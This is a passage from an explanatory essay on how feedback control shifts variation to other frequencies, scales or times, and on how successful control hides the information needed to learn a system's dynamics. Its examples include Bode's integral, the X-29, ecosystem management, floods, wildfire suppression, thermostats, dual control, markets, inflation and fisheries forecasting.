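Machine-learning researchers have made more use of experiments. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* runs the planner, corrects the trajectories it produces and retrains the model on them, so that the model learns about the states the planner tends to reach. *Beyond Conservatism* keeps the deployed policy cautious but uses online interaction to improve the model. Both methods need a way to find out what unfamiliar actions do. A simulator or a laboratory robot makes this easier because it can be reset after a failure. A controller without such a test bed has to learn by taking actions with uncertain effects in the same environment it is trying to control.

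## Variation moved to other times and scales

Even a controller that knows exactly what its actions do can make some disturbances worse when its corrections arrive late. Suppose the caretaker of an office sets the heating each morning to cancel the previous day's weather. If a cold spell arrives and stays 3 degrees below normal, the office is 3 degrees too cold on the first day and exactly right afterwards. But if the weather alternates daily between 3 degrees above normal and 3 below, each correction adds to that day's error, and the office swings 6 degrees either side of its target instead of the 3 it would swing with no correction. The same rule reduces the temperature swings caused by weather cycles longer than six days and increases those caused by shorter ones.

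The caretaker could pick a rule that handles the alternating weather better, but under fairly general conditions, any rule that shrinks some cycles enlarges others.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

Engineers treat a disturbance as a sum of waves. The seasons are a low-frequency wave, and gusts of wind are high-frequency waves. For each frequency $\omega$, the sensitivity $|S(j\omega)|$ is the wave's size with feedback control divided by its size without it. (The $j$ is the imaginary unit.) A sensitivity of 0.1 means feedback has reduced the wave to a tenth of its size, and a sensitivity of 2 means feedback has doubled it.

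A result named after Hendrik Bode, an engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers in the 1940s, fixes the total of the logarithm of the sensitivity over all frequencies:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega \;=\; \pi\sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i)$$

The sum on the right covers each way a deviation can grow if nobody corrects it, and $\mathrm{Re}(p_i)$ is the rate of growth. A stable system has no such growth, so the sum is zero. Damping makes the logarithm negative and amplification makes it positive, so in a stable system the two must cancel.

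In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) compares a controller's designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. He stresses that this holds for every controller that stabilises the system, whatever method the designer used.

Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, states the formula for linear systems with one input and one output, whose characteristics stay the same over time. For the formula to hold, the combined response of system and controller must also fall off faster than in inverse proportion to frequency. Chen, in *Principles of feedback design*, shows that if the response falls off exactly in inverse proportion, the total can be negative, and feedback then damps more than it amplifies. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) treats the limits more generally, relating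 them to how fast deviations grow or fade with and without the controller.

### What tenfold damping costs

Suppose a controller reduces all disturbances in a band of frequencies 1 unit wide to a tenth of their size. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is −2.3, so amplification at other frequencies has to contribute 2.3. If the controller can spread this evenly over 10 units, each gets 0.23, and disturbances there grow by a factor of $e^{0.23}$, or 1.26. If only 2 units are available, each gets 1.15, and disturbances there grow by a factor of 3.2.

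The right-hand side is larger for an unstable system. If deviations grow at a rate of 0.5, doubling every 1.4 units of time, it increases by $0.5\pi$, about 1.6.

| Width available for amplification | Amplification, stable system | Amplification, unstable system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 1.26 times | 1.47 times |
| 2 units | 3.2 times | 6.9 times |

Stein argues that a designer cannot make the amplification unnoticeable by spreading it thinly over many frequencies, because the controller would have to respond very precisely at high frequencies. Real equipment cannot do this because sensors lag, computers take samples at intervals and metal bends. He calls the range of frequencies over which the equipment still behaves as designed the available bandwidth, and nearly all the damping and amplification has to fit inside it.

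His main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers accepted instability in exchange for aerodynamic efficiency, and in some flight conditions an uncorrected pitching motion grew at a rate of 6 per second. Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 radians per second (a full cycle is about 6.3 radians) and wanted good damping up to 3. Under his simplified sensitivity curve, the smallest possible peak is

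$$\exp\!\left(\frac{6\pi + 3}{40}\right) \approx 1.7$$

so some disturbances had to become at least 70% larger. That was too much to guarantee the usual military safety margins. Several design teams argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, and the aircraft flew only after officials relaxed the requirements.

Grauer checked this account against detailed models of the aircraft. He confirmed Stein's general conclusions but not his reasons for choosing 40. For instance, Stein thought the fuselage began to bend at about 40 radians per second, but according to NASA documents, the first such vibrations occur at about 70. Replacing 40 with 70 in the formula would lower the minimum peak to 1.4, so this minimum depends heavily on the equipment. In the detailed models, the actual peaks were 2.0 and 2.7 in the two most unstable cases, where deviations grew at about 5 per second.

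### When total variation still falls

Bode's integral conserves the logarithm of the sensitivity, so the total variance can still fall. The total variance is the sum, over all frequencies, of the squared sensitivity times the disturbance's variance. Suppose the disturbance has a variance of 100 in the band the controller damps, which is one unit wide, and a variance of 1 spread over the next 10 units. If the controller reduces the 100 to 1, the variance in the other 10 units rises from 1 to 1.6, and the total falls from 101 to 2.6. Even if the amplification has to fit into 2 units that contain all the remaining variance, the total falls to 11.

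The result reverses if the disturbance is equally strong everywhere. If each of the 11 units has a variance of 1, tenfold damping in one raises the total variance from 11 to about 16. Such control therefore reduces total variance when disturbances are strong where it damps and weak where it amplifies, and most successful engineering relies on this.

More variation also does not always make forecasts worse. Suppose the temperature outside the caretaker's office is independent from day to day, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. His rule raises the standard deviation of the office temperature to 1.4 degrees. But he knows the past temperatures and his own setting, so only tomorrow's outside temperature is uncertain, and his error one day ahead is 1 degree, the same as without control. Two days ahead, he knows neither the outside temperature nor the correction he will make, so his error is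 1.4 degrees instead of 1.

### A lake, a fishery and a grassland

In ecology, slow variation can be more dangerous than fast variation. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) examined what happens when managers continually reduce variation on a scale of two to four years. They used three established models, each with a desirable state that can collapse into a worse one. The "safe operating space" is the set of conditions under which the desirable state is unlikely to collapse.

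The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, which phosphorus pollution can turn from clear to murky and full of algae. Without random shocks, the modelled lake stays clear below 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre per year, goes through cycles between 1.47 and 1.84 grams, and stays murky above 1.84 grams. A simulated manager runs a sewage plant and briefly raises or lowers its discharge to offset recent shocks. This made water quality steadier over periods shorter than about six years but more variable over longer ones. Under this management, the lake left its clear state at lower average pollution and spent less time clear overall.

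In the fishery, too much fishing makes a large, stable stock collapse to a small one. Carpenter and colleagues tried two kinds of management. One smoothed the environmental shocks directly, which real managers can seldom do, and the other kept the catch steady by adjusting it each year. Both made the stock collapse at a lower fishing intensity than it did without smoothing. Steadying the catch also raised the average catch slightly, so heavier fishing caused part of the damage in that version.

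In the third model, cattle graze a dry grassland that woody plants can take over. The manager controls the woody plants, for example with fire or herbicide, to keep the amount of grass steady from year to year. Grass declined smoothly as the number of cattle rose without this policy, but under it the grass disappeared at a stocking level that would otherwise have been sustainable.

A simplified model of a fish stock shows why slow variation is more dangerous. Each year's shortfall is 80% of the previous year's plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1, and the stock collapses if the shortfall reaches 5. If the shocks are independent, good years often cancel bad ones, the stock's standard deviation is 1.7, and the shortfall exceeds 5 about 0.1% of the time. If a manager's smoothing leaves the shocks equally large but gives each one a correlation of 0.5 with the last, bad years come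 in runs. The stock's standard deviation rises to 2.5, and the shortfall exceeds 5 about 2.5% of the time.

The same change makes next year easier to forecast, because each shock now helps predict the next. The typical error one year ahead falls from 1 to 0.87, so a manager who judged the policy by annual forecasts would think it was working. But the typical error many years ahead rises from 1.7 to 2.5, even before counting the collapse.

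Carl Folke, one of Carpenter's co-authors, similarly said in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's article *Don't fence me in* that tight control might make the benefits people get from ecosystems predictable in the short term but unpredictable in the long term. The paper's results fit this, although it measured variance and collapse and didn't test any forecasts. The article's further claim that managing for predictable outcomes backfires "more often than not" goes beyond the evidence, because the paper's three models were chosen for their ability to collapse and so are weak evidence of how often real management fails.

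The simulated managers also follow simple smoothing rules that are far from the best available. Carpenter and colleagues note that no theory as complete as Bode's exists for nonlinear systems like these, so the models show that smoothing can cause collapse but don't prove that it must. *Should I stay or should I go?*, a later paper that models people foraging in two habitats, found a similar trade-off between steadier conditions and a larger safe operating space.

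Carpenter and colleagues also cite evidence from irrigation, in addition to their models. Farmers in the Goulburn–Broken catchment in Australia concentrated on valuable crops, and their system coped well with the market and climate swings that affected those crops. Meanwhile, the groundwater became saltier until the whole region was close to a critical threshold. The Pumpa irrigation system in Nepal likewise became good at handling familiar fluctuations but vulnerable to long-term changes in climate and institutions. In *Managing variance* (2015), a commentary on Carpenter's paper, John Anderies, who co-wrote the Pumpa study, places the problem among the key policy challenges of the Anthropocene, the present period of large human influence on the planet.

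### The pathology of command and control

Ecologists made the general argument long before these simulations. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, used "pathology" to mean the loss of resilience that follows when managers narrow an ecosystem's natural range of variation. Resilience here means the ability to absorb a shock without changing into a different kind of system. They recommended preserving the important kinds and ranges of natural variation.

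The pathology has a social side that the three models leave out. In Holling and Meffe's account, control usually succeeds at first, so the agency in charge concentrates on making it more efficient and pays less attention to the ecosystem. Industries and towns invest on the assumption that control will continue. When a surprise comes, they demand more control, even though the earlier control made the surprise more likely.

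Carpenter and colleagues, citing Holling and Meffe, put part of this argument into equations. They also list consequences that their simulations did not test. Organisms that never experience moderate stress may lose the ability to cope with it, and a system without disturbances may stop adapting to gradual change. Managers may also lose the variation they could use to learn how the system works or notice that it is becoming fragile.

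Bode's integral gives only limited support to the broader pathology that Holling and Meffe describe. It applies to a fixed linear system, where feedback changes the size of each wave but not the system itself. In Holling and Meffe's account, the system changes under control, as when grasses give way to shrubs or towns spread across a floodplain. That can happen even where total variation has fallen, so evidence for the pathology has to come from the managed systems themselves.

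### Levees and larger floods

Rivers can offer such evidence because people have altered many of them to prevent floods. *Climatic control of Mississippi River flood hazard amplified by river engineering* (Munoz, Giosan and colleagues, 2018) examines the lower Mississippi, where engineering had changed the channel and sediment. Researchers disagreed about how these changes affected floods, partly because direct measurements of river flow often cover too short a period. Munoz and colleagues therefore reconstructed about five centuries of floods from natural records, including lake sediments and tree rings.

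They found that the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year, had become 20% larger. *More Than Climate, Engineering Worsening Flooding Along Mississippi*, from the University of Alabama, a co-author's university, attributes three-quarters of the increase, or about 15 percentage points, to engineering. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Human Engineered Changes on Mississippi River Increased Extreme Floods* dates the whole 20% increase to the past 150 years, whereas Scientific American's *Taming the Mighty Mississippi May Have Caused Bigger Floods* (2018) dates it to the past five centuries, with most of it in the last 150 years.

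The evidence that floods grew larger comes from physical traces they left. How much of the increase engineering caused is less certain, because estimating it requires working out how large the floods would have been on an unaltered river. Engineers also straightened and confined the river to help shipping, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with suppressing smaller floods. The study supports the claim that control made large floods larger, but it doesn't measure how much variation the levees removed elsewhere.

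Larger floods can be as predictable as smaller ones. Suppose the highest flow of each year follows a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for floods, with a standard deviation a fifth of the mean. If engineering makes every flood 20% larger, the river exceeds the old 100-year flow about once in 18 years. A planner relying on old records would expect one such flood per century and see five or six. If the planner knew about the change, they could correct the estimate, and forecasts a few days ahead might be as good as before.

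Flood damage can be harder to forecast than the river's flow. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, levees stop routine floods so reliably that whole communities now live on former floodplains. Suppose that without a levee the river floods some fields in half of all years, at a cost of 1 each time. The average annual cost is 0.5, and so is the typical forecast error. Now suppose a levee fails only one year in fifty, but each failure costs 30 because people have built a town behind it. The average cost rises only to 0.6, while the typical error rises to 4.2. If nobody had moved in and a failure cost only 3, the error would be 0.4, slightly lower than without the levee, so nearly all the added uncertainty in this example comes from building the town.

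### Putting out the fires that are easy to put out

Fire suppression can make later fires worse in two ways. First, it delays burning, because a fire that crews put out leaves behind wood and brush that a later fire can burn. Second, crews can put out most fires in mild weather but often fail in extreme heat and wind, so the fires that escape them burn mainly in extreme conditions. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) isolated this second effect, which they call the suppression bias, in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation*. It would operate even if fuel never accumulated.

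Suppose a region has 900 moderate fires and 100 severe ones, and crews stop 95% of the moderate fires and 20% of the severe ones. The fires that still spread are 45 moderate and 80 severe. The share of severe fires has risen from 10% to 64%, although their number has fallen from 100 to 80. Anyone who looked only at the fires that spread would think that fires had become much more severe.

The bias also makes burned area grow by a larger percentage as the climate warms. Suppose each severe fire burns three times the area of a moderate one, and warming turns 100 of the moderate fires into severe ones. Without suppression, the burned area rises by 17%. With suppression, it rises by 82%, because warming turns fires that crews can stop into fires they can't. Even after this rise, the area burned under suppression is less than half of what would burn without it.

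Kreider and colleagues tested this in a simulation, not in real forests. Over a human lifetime, the simulated effect of the bias was larger than that of either fuel accumulation or climate change alone. Suppression also made the effects of the simulated fires more severe and less diverse. If the fires that escape are more alike, it could become easier to predict how a given fire will burn, even though the result is worse. The simulation does not show whether it also becomes easier to predict when a fire will escape.

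### Would a longer horizon help?

Defenders of control can reply that these failures come from short-sighted controllers. The simulated managers ignored anything more than a few years ahead. A controller that cared about the next fifty years would count a collapse as a harm and choose differently.

Carpenter and colleagues' own grassland model supports this reply. In a second policy, they again controlled the woody plants, but did so to reduce the slow variation and accepted more variation from year to year. Grass then stayed abundant at every stocking level they tested. Kreider and colleagues similarly recommend letting some fires burn when conditions are mild enough to do so safely. The collapses in the simulations and the suppression bias therefore depend on the policy, not on control as such.

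A longer horizon is hard to put into practice, however. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a few years is also the length of an election cycle or a term in office, and that the public may reject a policy that makes harvests less steady now. The controller also needs to know about slow variation and thresholds it has never crossed. Measuring a fifty-year cycle requires records covering several such cycles, which few rivers or fisheries have. Because a collapse may be irreversible, the controller can't rely on short forecasts and later corrections, as Millner and Heyen's decision-maker could when adjustment was easy.

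Bode's integral still applies to a far-sighted controller. The controller can choose where the amplification goes, and may put it where disturbances are weak or harmless, but it cannot avoid the amplification within the integral's conditions. It could do better with faster equipment or by sensing disturbances before they arrive, as Conant and Ashby's cow does through its skin, but a longer horizon alone provides neither.

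The integral's restriction to linear controllers leaves open whether a cleverer one could escape. Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, proved a different limit that covers any controller acting only on past information, including one that learns. The disturbance can follow any distribution, provided that it doesn't depend on the system's starting state and that corrections take at least one step to have an effect. The typical error then satisfies

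$$\text{typical error} \;\ge\; \frac{2^{h}}{\sqrt{2\pi e}}$$

where $h$ is the entropy, in a version for continuous quantities, of the next disturbance given all the earlier ones. For disturbances that follow a bell curve, the right-hand side equals the error of the best possible forecast one step ahead. If the weather alternates perfectly, that error is zero, and a caretaker who noticed the pattern could cancel it completely. If each day's weather is independent of the last, no controller can make the office steadier than the weather.

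Fang and Zhu's bound sets a minimum for the error at each step and shows that planning further ahead cannot remove the part of a disturbance that nobody could have foreseen. Many controllers, including those in the ecosystem models, may have errors far above this minimum, so the bound doesn't imply that removing variation in one place creates it in another.

A controller's limited strength is another constraint that foresight doesn't remove. Stein points out that if a system is unstable and the controller can push only so hard or so fast, some deviations will be too large to correct. In his simulations of the X-29, the aircraft followed small commands with a large overshoot, but once its control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, a slightly larger command sent it out of control. Press reports blamed a similar limit for the crash of a Swedish Gripen fighter in 1989. A designer can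 reduce the danger by making the controller respond more slowly, but Bode's integral implies that the aircraft will then handle ordinary disturbances less well.

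## Information lost when control succeeds

Carpenter and colleagues warned that managers who smooth out an ecosystem's variation may lose the data they need to understand it. Anyone who tries to learn about a system while holding it steady has the same problem.

### Friedman's thermostat

The economist Milton Friedman illustrated the difficulty with a thermostat. *Milton Friedman's Thermostat Analogy* (2019) uses a version from another economist, Nick Rowe, in which someone studies the records of a house with a good thermostat. The boiler burns more fuel on colder days, but the inside temperature stays constant, so it correlates with neither fuel use nor the outside temperature. Anyone who relied on these correlations would conclude that burning fuel does not warm the house, and might turn off the boiler to save money.

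Small errors in control do not remove the illusion. Suppose the weather alone would move the room's temperature with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the thermostat offsets this with a typical error of 0.3 degrees. Let $W$ be the weather's effect on the room, $F$ the boiler's effect, $e$ the thermostat's error and $T$ the room's distance from its target, all in degrees:

$$T = W + F, \qquad F = -(W+e) \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = -e$$

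One degree's worth of heating really does raise the temperature by one degree. But a line fitted to the records of $T$ against $F$ has a slope of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,F)}{\mathrm{Var}(F)} = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_W^2+\sigma_e^2} = \frac{0.09}{25.09} \approx 0.004$$

so the boiler seems to have 0.4% of its true effect. A better thermostat would make the estimate even smaller.

An analyst with exact weather records could recover the true effect here, because the thermostat's errors are unrelated to the weather. On two equally cold days the boiler gives slightly different amounts of heat, so the room's temperature differs too. This doesn't work if the controller makes the same error every time. Durusau quotes a version in which a driver uses the accelerator to keep a steady speed over hills. Suppose a hill would slow the car by 10 km/h, but the driver expects 9 and presses the pedal just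 enough to make up 9. The car then slows by 1 km/h on every such hill, which is the driver's error and not the effect of the hill or the pedal. More driving won't separate the two effects, because she always presses the pedal equally hard on the same hill.

### One record, many systems

Engineers call the general task closed-loop identification: working out how a system behaves from data collected while a feedback controller is running it. Take a system in which a fraction $a$ of each deviation $x_t$ carries over to the next step, a unit of action has effect $b$, and the controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation:

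$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = -g\,x_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_{t+1} = (a-bg)\,x_t + w_t$$

Suppose the system is the random walk from earlier, with $a$ and $b$ both 1, and the controller cancels 80% of each deviation. The records then show that 20% of each deviation carries over, but however long they run, they establish only that $a - 0.8b = 0.2$. A system with $a = 1.8$ and $b = 2$ would produce the same records. So would one with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0$, in which deviations fade by themselves and the controller's actions have no effect.

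All of these systems imply the same forecasts while the policy stays the same, with a typical error of about 1.02 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. They differ in what would happen if the controller stopped. Someone who believed the actions did nothing would expect the typical error to stay at 1.02, but after 100 steps without control it would be 10. Successful control can therefore leave a forecaster with accurate forecasts for the current policy and very bad ones for any other.

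Changing the policy solves the problem. If the controller cancels 40% instead of 80%, the carry-over rises from 20% to 60%. Dividing this 0.4 rise by the 0.4 drop in $g$ gives $b = 1$, and $a = 1$ follows. The controller can also keep its policy and add small random pushes. Because the pushes are unrelated to the system's state, an analyst can separate their effects from everything else.

If these pushes have a standard deviation of $s$, estimating $b$ to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about $100/s^2$ steps. Pushes with $s = 0.3$ need about 1,100 steps and raise the typical deviation from 1.02 to 1.07. Pushes with $s = 1$ need only 100 steps but raise it to 1.44. The squared deviations they add total about 104 in both cases, so the controller can shorten the experiment by using larger pushes, but changing their size does not reduce that total.

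### Acting to steer and acting to learn

In the early 1960s the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum developed a general theory of this trade-off, which he called dual control. An action changes the system, and its result also gives the controller information to use later. The action that works best now often produces little information, so a controller that plans ahead should sometimes accept a worse immediate result to learn more.

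Suppose a constant disturbance holds an outcome 10 units above its target. The controller can push by any amount $u$ in each period, but it thinks there is a 50% chance that its actuator is wired backwards. Pushing moves the outcome to $10+u$ or $10-u$, so the expected squared miss is $100 + u^2$. If the controller considers only the current period, its best action is to do nothing. Doing nothing gives it no information about the wiring, so it makes the same choice every period and always misses by 10.

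A push of 4 moves the outcome to 14 or 6, for an expected squared miss of 116, which is 16 more than doing nothing. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the controller can tell from the result, with near certainty, which way the actuator works, and can cancel the disturbance from the next period on. A push of 1 would add only 1 to the expected squared miss, but the controller would misjudge the actuator's direction about 16% of the time.

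This is the extreme case of Brainard's caution, in which the average effect of an action is zero, so the best single push is also zero. Feldbaum's controller chooses differently because it counts the value of what it will learn. The best policy is hard to calculate because the controller has to consider, for every future period, each possible action, each result that could follow, how that result would change its estimates, and what it would then do. The number of cases grows so fast that exact solutions exist only for simple problems, so practical controllers usually add random pushes or a bonus for informative actions instead.

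### Mistaking noise for structure

Controllers that must keep adapting cannot always wait for an experiment. They update their estimates from whatever variation remains under control, and if control has gone well, most of that variation is noise. Patzelt's physics dissertation, *Instability and Information* (2014), develops the consequences of an idea he had worked out with his supervisor, Klaus Pawelzik, which they call information annihilation instability. When a stick balanced on a fingertip starts to fall, its movement shows where it is heading. Once the person balancing it has brought it upright, the only movement left comes from the jitter of the hand and the air, and a controller that keeps adapting will respond to this movement as if it were the start of a fall.

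To see this in numbers, let a deviation $y$ grow at a rate $\vartheta$, so that its speed is $\vartheta y$. The controller estimates $\vartheta$ by dividing the observed speed by the observed deviation. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ affects the speed, the variance of any unbiased estimate satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\vartheta) \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{E}(y^2)}$$

Say the true rate is 4 per second and the noise is 4 millimetres per second. At a deviation of 10 millimetres, a single observation gives an estimate of 4 with a standard error of 0.4. At 1 millimetre, the standard error is 4, so the controller can't tell a falling stick from a stationary one. As the deviation approaches zero, the standard error grows without limit.

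Patzelt turns this into a minimal model with discrete steps. Without control, each deviation would be $\alpha$ times the last one plus a random disturbance $\beta$. The controller doesn't know $\alpha$, estimates it from the two latest observations and cancels the movement it predicts. Its estimate is then wrong by the previous disturbance divided by the previous deviation, which gives

$$y_{t+1} = -\frac{\beta_{t-1}}{y_{t-1}}\,y_t + \beta_t$$

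Suppose the deviation is 0.1, the controller's estimate of $\alpha$ is correct, and a disturbance of 1 raises the deviation to 1. The controller attributes the jump to the system, overestimates $\alpha$ by 10 and pushes back ten units too far. The deviation is now about −10, which is so much larger than the noise that the controller can soon estimate $\alpha$ well. Control improves, the deviation shrinks, and the process can start again.

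In this model the chance of a deviation larger than $x$ falls only in proportion to $1/x$, so errors ten times as large are a tenth as frequent, and the average squared error is infinite. A controller that knew $\alpha$ would have a typical error of 1. The equation does not contain $\alpha$, so this controller would produce the same extreme errors even if $\alpha$ were zero and the system needed no control.

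A longer memory reduces the danger. In simulations, a controller that uses five observations instead of two makes errors of ten times the size 10,000 times less often. If $\alpha$ never changed, the controller could average over its whole history and the problem would fade. Patzelt's controller assumes only that $\alpha$ stays constant for a moment, which makes sense in a changing environment but leaves it with little data when the system is quiet.

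### Two ways to balance a stick

People do seem to adapt this quickly. In a realistic version of the model with a human reaction time, Patzelt found that a memory about as long as the reaction time gave the smallest average squared error. With a memory this short, the controller can cancel random trends as they appear, but it occasionally makes a large mistake. If people face the same trade-off, they should be able to avoid the large mistakes by accepting bigger errors on average.

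He tested this by having volunteers move a slider to keep a cursor under a target. The computer moved the target away from the cursor at a speed proportional to the distance between them. One group had to minimise the standard deviation of that distance, and the other its kurtosis, a measure of how much rare, large errors dominate (a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3). Each person practised on four consecutive days, in up to about ten three-minute trials. After exclusions, nine people remained in the first group and eight in the second.

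By the fourth day, the first group had a median standard deviation of about 1 millimetre and a median kurtosis of 5.3, compared with 9.2 millimetres and 2.7 in the second group. Members of the second group had found various ways to keep the target away from the balance point, such as swinging it from side to side or letting it drift slowly across the screen.

Small movements might have caused the first group's heavy tails if, for example, people could not see tiny errors. To test this, Patzelt sometimes shook the target at random. This made the first group's errors about six times as large but didn't significantly change their kurtosis.

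The second group was not safer in absolute terms, however. An error five times the first group's standard deviation is 5 millimetres, only about half of an ordinary error in the second group. The second group avoided only errors that were large compared with its usual ones. This helps only if someone has prepared for errors of the usual size, for instance by building a wall just high enough to contain them.

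Other mechanisms can produce similar statistics. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* models people as correcting the stick only some of the time. Its best-fitting models lay close to the boundary between stable and unstable control, which could account for the heavy tails. Patzelt objects to such explanations because people show the same bursts of error in easy tasks, where they can keep control for minutes and should be far from that boundary. A fixed defect in human muscles also would not explain why his two groups, who performed the same task with different goals, had such different error distributions.

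### A market that learns from itself

*An Inherent Instability of Efficient Markets* (Patzelt and Pawelzik, 2013) applies the idea to trading. In its simulated market, traders who exploit a predictable price change push the price in a way that removes that predictable change. Together they act like an adaptive controller, although no single controller steadies the market.

Each of 1,024 trading strategies starts with equal amounts of money and stock. Every day the market receives one of 512 possible signals. Each strategy's response to each signal is chosen at random and then fixed. It offers either part of its money for stock or part of its stock for money. The ratio of money to stock on offer sets the price. Strategies that trade well become richer and so have more influence on later prices. Patzelt and Pawelzik proved that this shift of wealth works like a learning rule that reduces the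 market's response to signals it has already encountered.

In one version, the signals come from outside, and all 512 are equally likely every day. Price changes shrink until only small fluctuations with a bell-shaped distribution remain. In the other version, the signal is the pattern of the market's rises and falls over the last nine days, which also has 512 possibilities. Price changes again become smaller on average, but the largest ones shrink much less. The distribution of price changes develops heavy tails similar to those of the Dow Jones index since 1900, and large changes come in clusters.

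Because the strategies, the trading rule and the number of signals are the same in both versions, the difference must come from the source of the signals. External signals all keep recurring whatever the market does, so the market keeps adapting to all of them. When the signals come from the market's own past, a calm market repeats a few patterns and adapts only to those. A slight overshoot can then produce a pattern that has not occurred for a long time. The distribution of wealth no longer suits that pattern, so the price jumps, and the jump leads to more unfamiliar patterns.

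Patzelt and Pawelzik varied the number of signals and the speed of trading, and found that the distribution of price changes had heavier tails when average price changes were more strongly suppressed. Price changes were also larger the longer it had been since the current signal last occurred. When the researchers made some outside signals much rarer than others, large price changes followed the rare ones too, so self-reference is not the only possible source of large jumps. With self-reference, however, the market's own success makes some signals rare even without uneven news from outside.

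The dissertation also reports an experiment in which 11 volunteers repeatedly bet on one side of a virtual seesaw. Before each turn, the computer added a weight to balance the previous turn's bets, so players won by betting against the change in the group's bets. If everyone tossed a coin, a lopsided turn would usually be followed by a more even one, and players could profit by betting against that return. Real players nearly removed this predictable pattern. Their split changed less from turn to turn than it would with coin tosses, but it more often had at least twice as many bets on one side as on the other, because without the tendency to return to an even split it could drift far from the middle.

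None of this shows that real markets crash for the same reason. Patzelt and Pawelzik say that confirming their theory would require identifying the signals that cause large price changes in a given market, which they did not attempt. That would be hard because traders can react to almost anything if they expect others to do so. The similarity to the Dow Jones is only weak evidence, since other models also match such data. *Noise and Financial Stylized Facts*, for example, also compares a market to a balanced stick, but its model needs added noise to behave realistically, and the strength of that noise was set by trial and error.

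In the review *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, Bouchaud (2024), a physicist at an investment firm, also suggests that attempts to stabilise an economy through regulation, monetary policy or learning may push it close to a point where small shocks have large effects. But he warns that the analogies with sticks and sandpiles may be misleading. One rival explanation is that some firms and investors are so large that their individual decisions can move a whole market.

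### Inflation before and after 2021

Control may have hidden the relationship between unemployment and inflation in the United States. As the first section described, Stock and Watson (2007) found that errors in forecasting inflation fell sharply after 1984, while unemployment stopped helping to predict it. Friedman's thermostat suggests one explanation. If a central bank raises interest rates whenever a strong job market threatens to push up prices, unemployment will no longer predict inflation, even if it affects inflation as much as before.

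McLeay and Tenreyro made this argument in 2019, in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*. They pointed out that a central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country and so cannot offset a boom in a single city. Comparing US cities, they found a stronger relationship between unemployment and inflation than in the national figures. This supports the idea that policy had hidden the relationship, but it does not show how much of the fall in forecast errors was due to policy.

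The period of stable inflation ended in 2021. Annual consumer price inflation rose from 1.4% that January to 9.1% in June 2022, then fell to about 3% by June 2023. In December 2020, Federal Reserve policymakers' median forecast for 2021 inflation, on their preferred index, was 1.8%, but the actual figure was above 5%. A year later, their median forecast for 2022 was 2.6%, and the result was again above 5%. Repeating the 2020 rate of just over 1% would have done no better, missing 2021 by more than 4 points. Stock and Watson's benchmark, which used a different price index, had a typical error of 0.62 points after 1984.

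Economists disagree about what these years revealed. Benigno and Eggertsson argued in 2023 that inflation rises steeply once job vacancies outnumber the unemployed. The quiet decades contained few such periods, so models fitted to data from those decades would have missed this. The same year, Bernanke and Blanchard attributed most of the initial rise in inflation to shortages and jumps in energy and food prices, and gave the job market a larger role only later in the episode. If they are right, better knowledge of the job market would not have prevented the first large forecast errors. Decades of small errors were a poor guide to how large an error could be, but a single episode that included a pandemic and a war can't establish that earlier success in controlling inflation made the surprise larger.

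### Models that forecast well and manage badly

Choosing a model for its accurate forecasts can also leave a manager worse off. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) simulates a manager who wants to conserve cormorants and to harvest both striped bass and the herring that the bass and cormorants eat, but who can count only the bass and the cormorants. One model forecasts both counted populations accurately. The best policy according to that model leads to a steady decline, as the model predicts, and achieves 38% of the possible benefit. A second model forecasts much less accurately, but its policy does almost as well as one based on the true equations.

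A simpler fishery shows how this can happen. Suppose a stock of size $x$ grows each year by $0.5x(1-x/100)$, and the manager catches whatever exceeds a chosen stock size. The best size is 50, where the stock grows fastest. The table compares the true equation with two mistaken models. The slow-growth model halves the growth rate. The small-stock model puts the growth rate at 0.7 and the largest sustainable stock at 60.

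| Model used | Stock size chosen | Catch forecast | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equation | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Slow-growth model | 50 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| Small-stock model | 30 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The slow-growth model's forecasts are wrong by half every year, but it leads to the best possible catch. The small-stock model makes perfect forecasts at the stock size it recommends, so a manager who uses it sees no reason to change and loses 16% of the possible catch. The error would appear only if the manager fished less for a while. At a stock of 50, the small-stock model predicts growth of 5.8, but the true growth is 12.5.

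In Boettiger's own version, the misleading model forecast better even when nobody fished. His managers compared forecasts with results every year and updated their confidence in each model. They began 99% confident in the model that gave the best policy, but after a single update they were nearly certain of the misleading one. He puts the value of this learning, relative to what the better policy would have earned, at −58% with two candidate models and −32% with 42, so ignoring the new data would have been more profitable.

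Boettiger does not claim to know how often this happens in real fisheries. The trap would not have arisen if the candidate models had included the true one. He expects it to be more common where systems are complex, managers observe only part of them and their choices are limited. Managers could try actions that aren't optimal under any of the models, as in dual control, though he adds that such exploration isn't always a good idea. They could also choose a policy that works acceptably under many models, or do without forecasts and raise the catch a little when the stock has grown and lower it when the stock has shrunk.

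### Models trained on their own output

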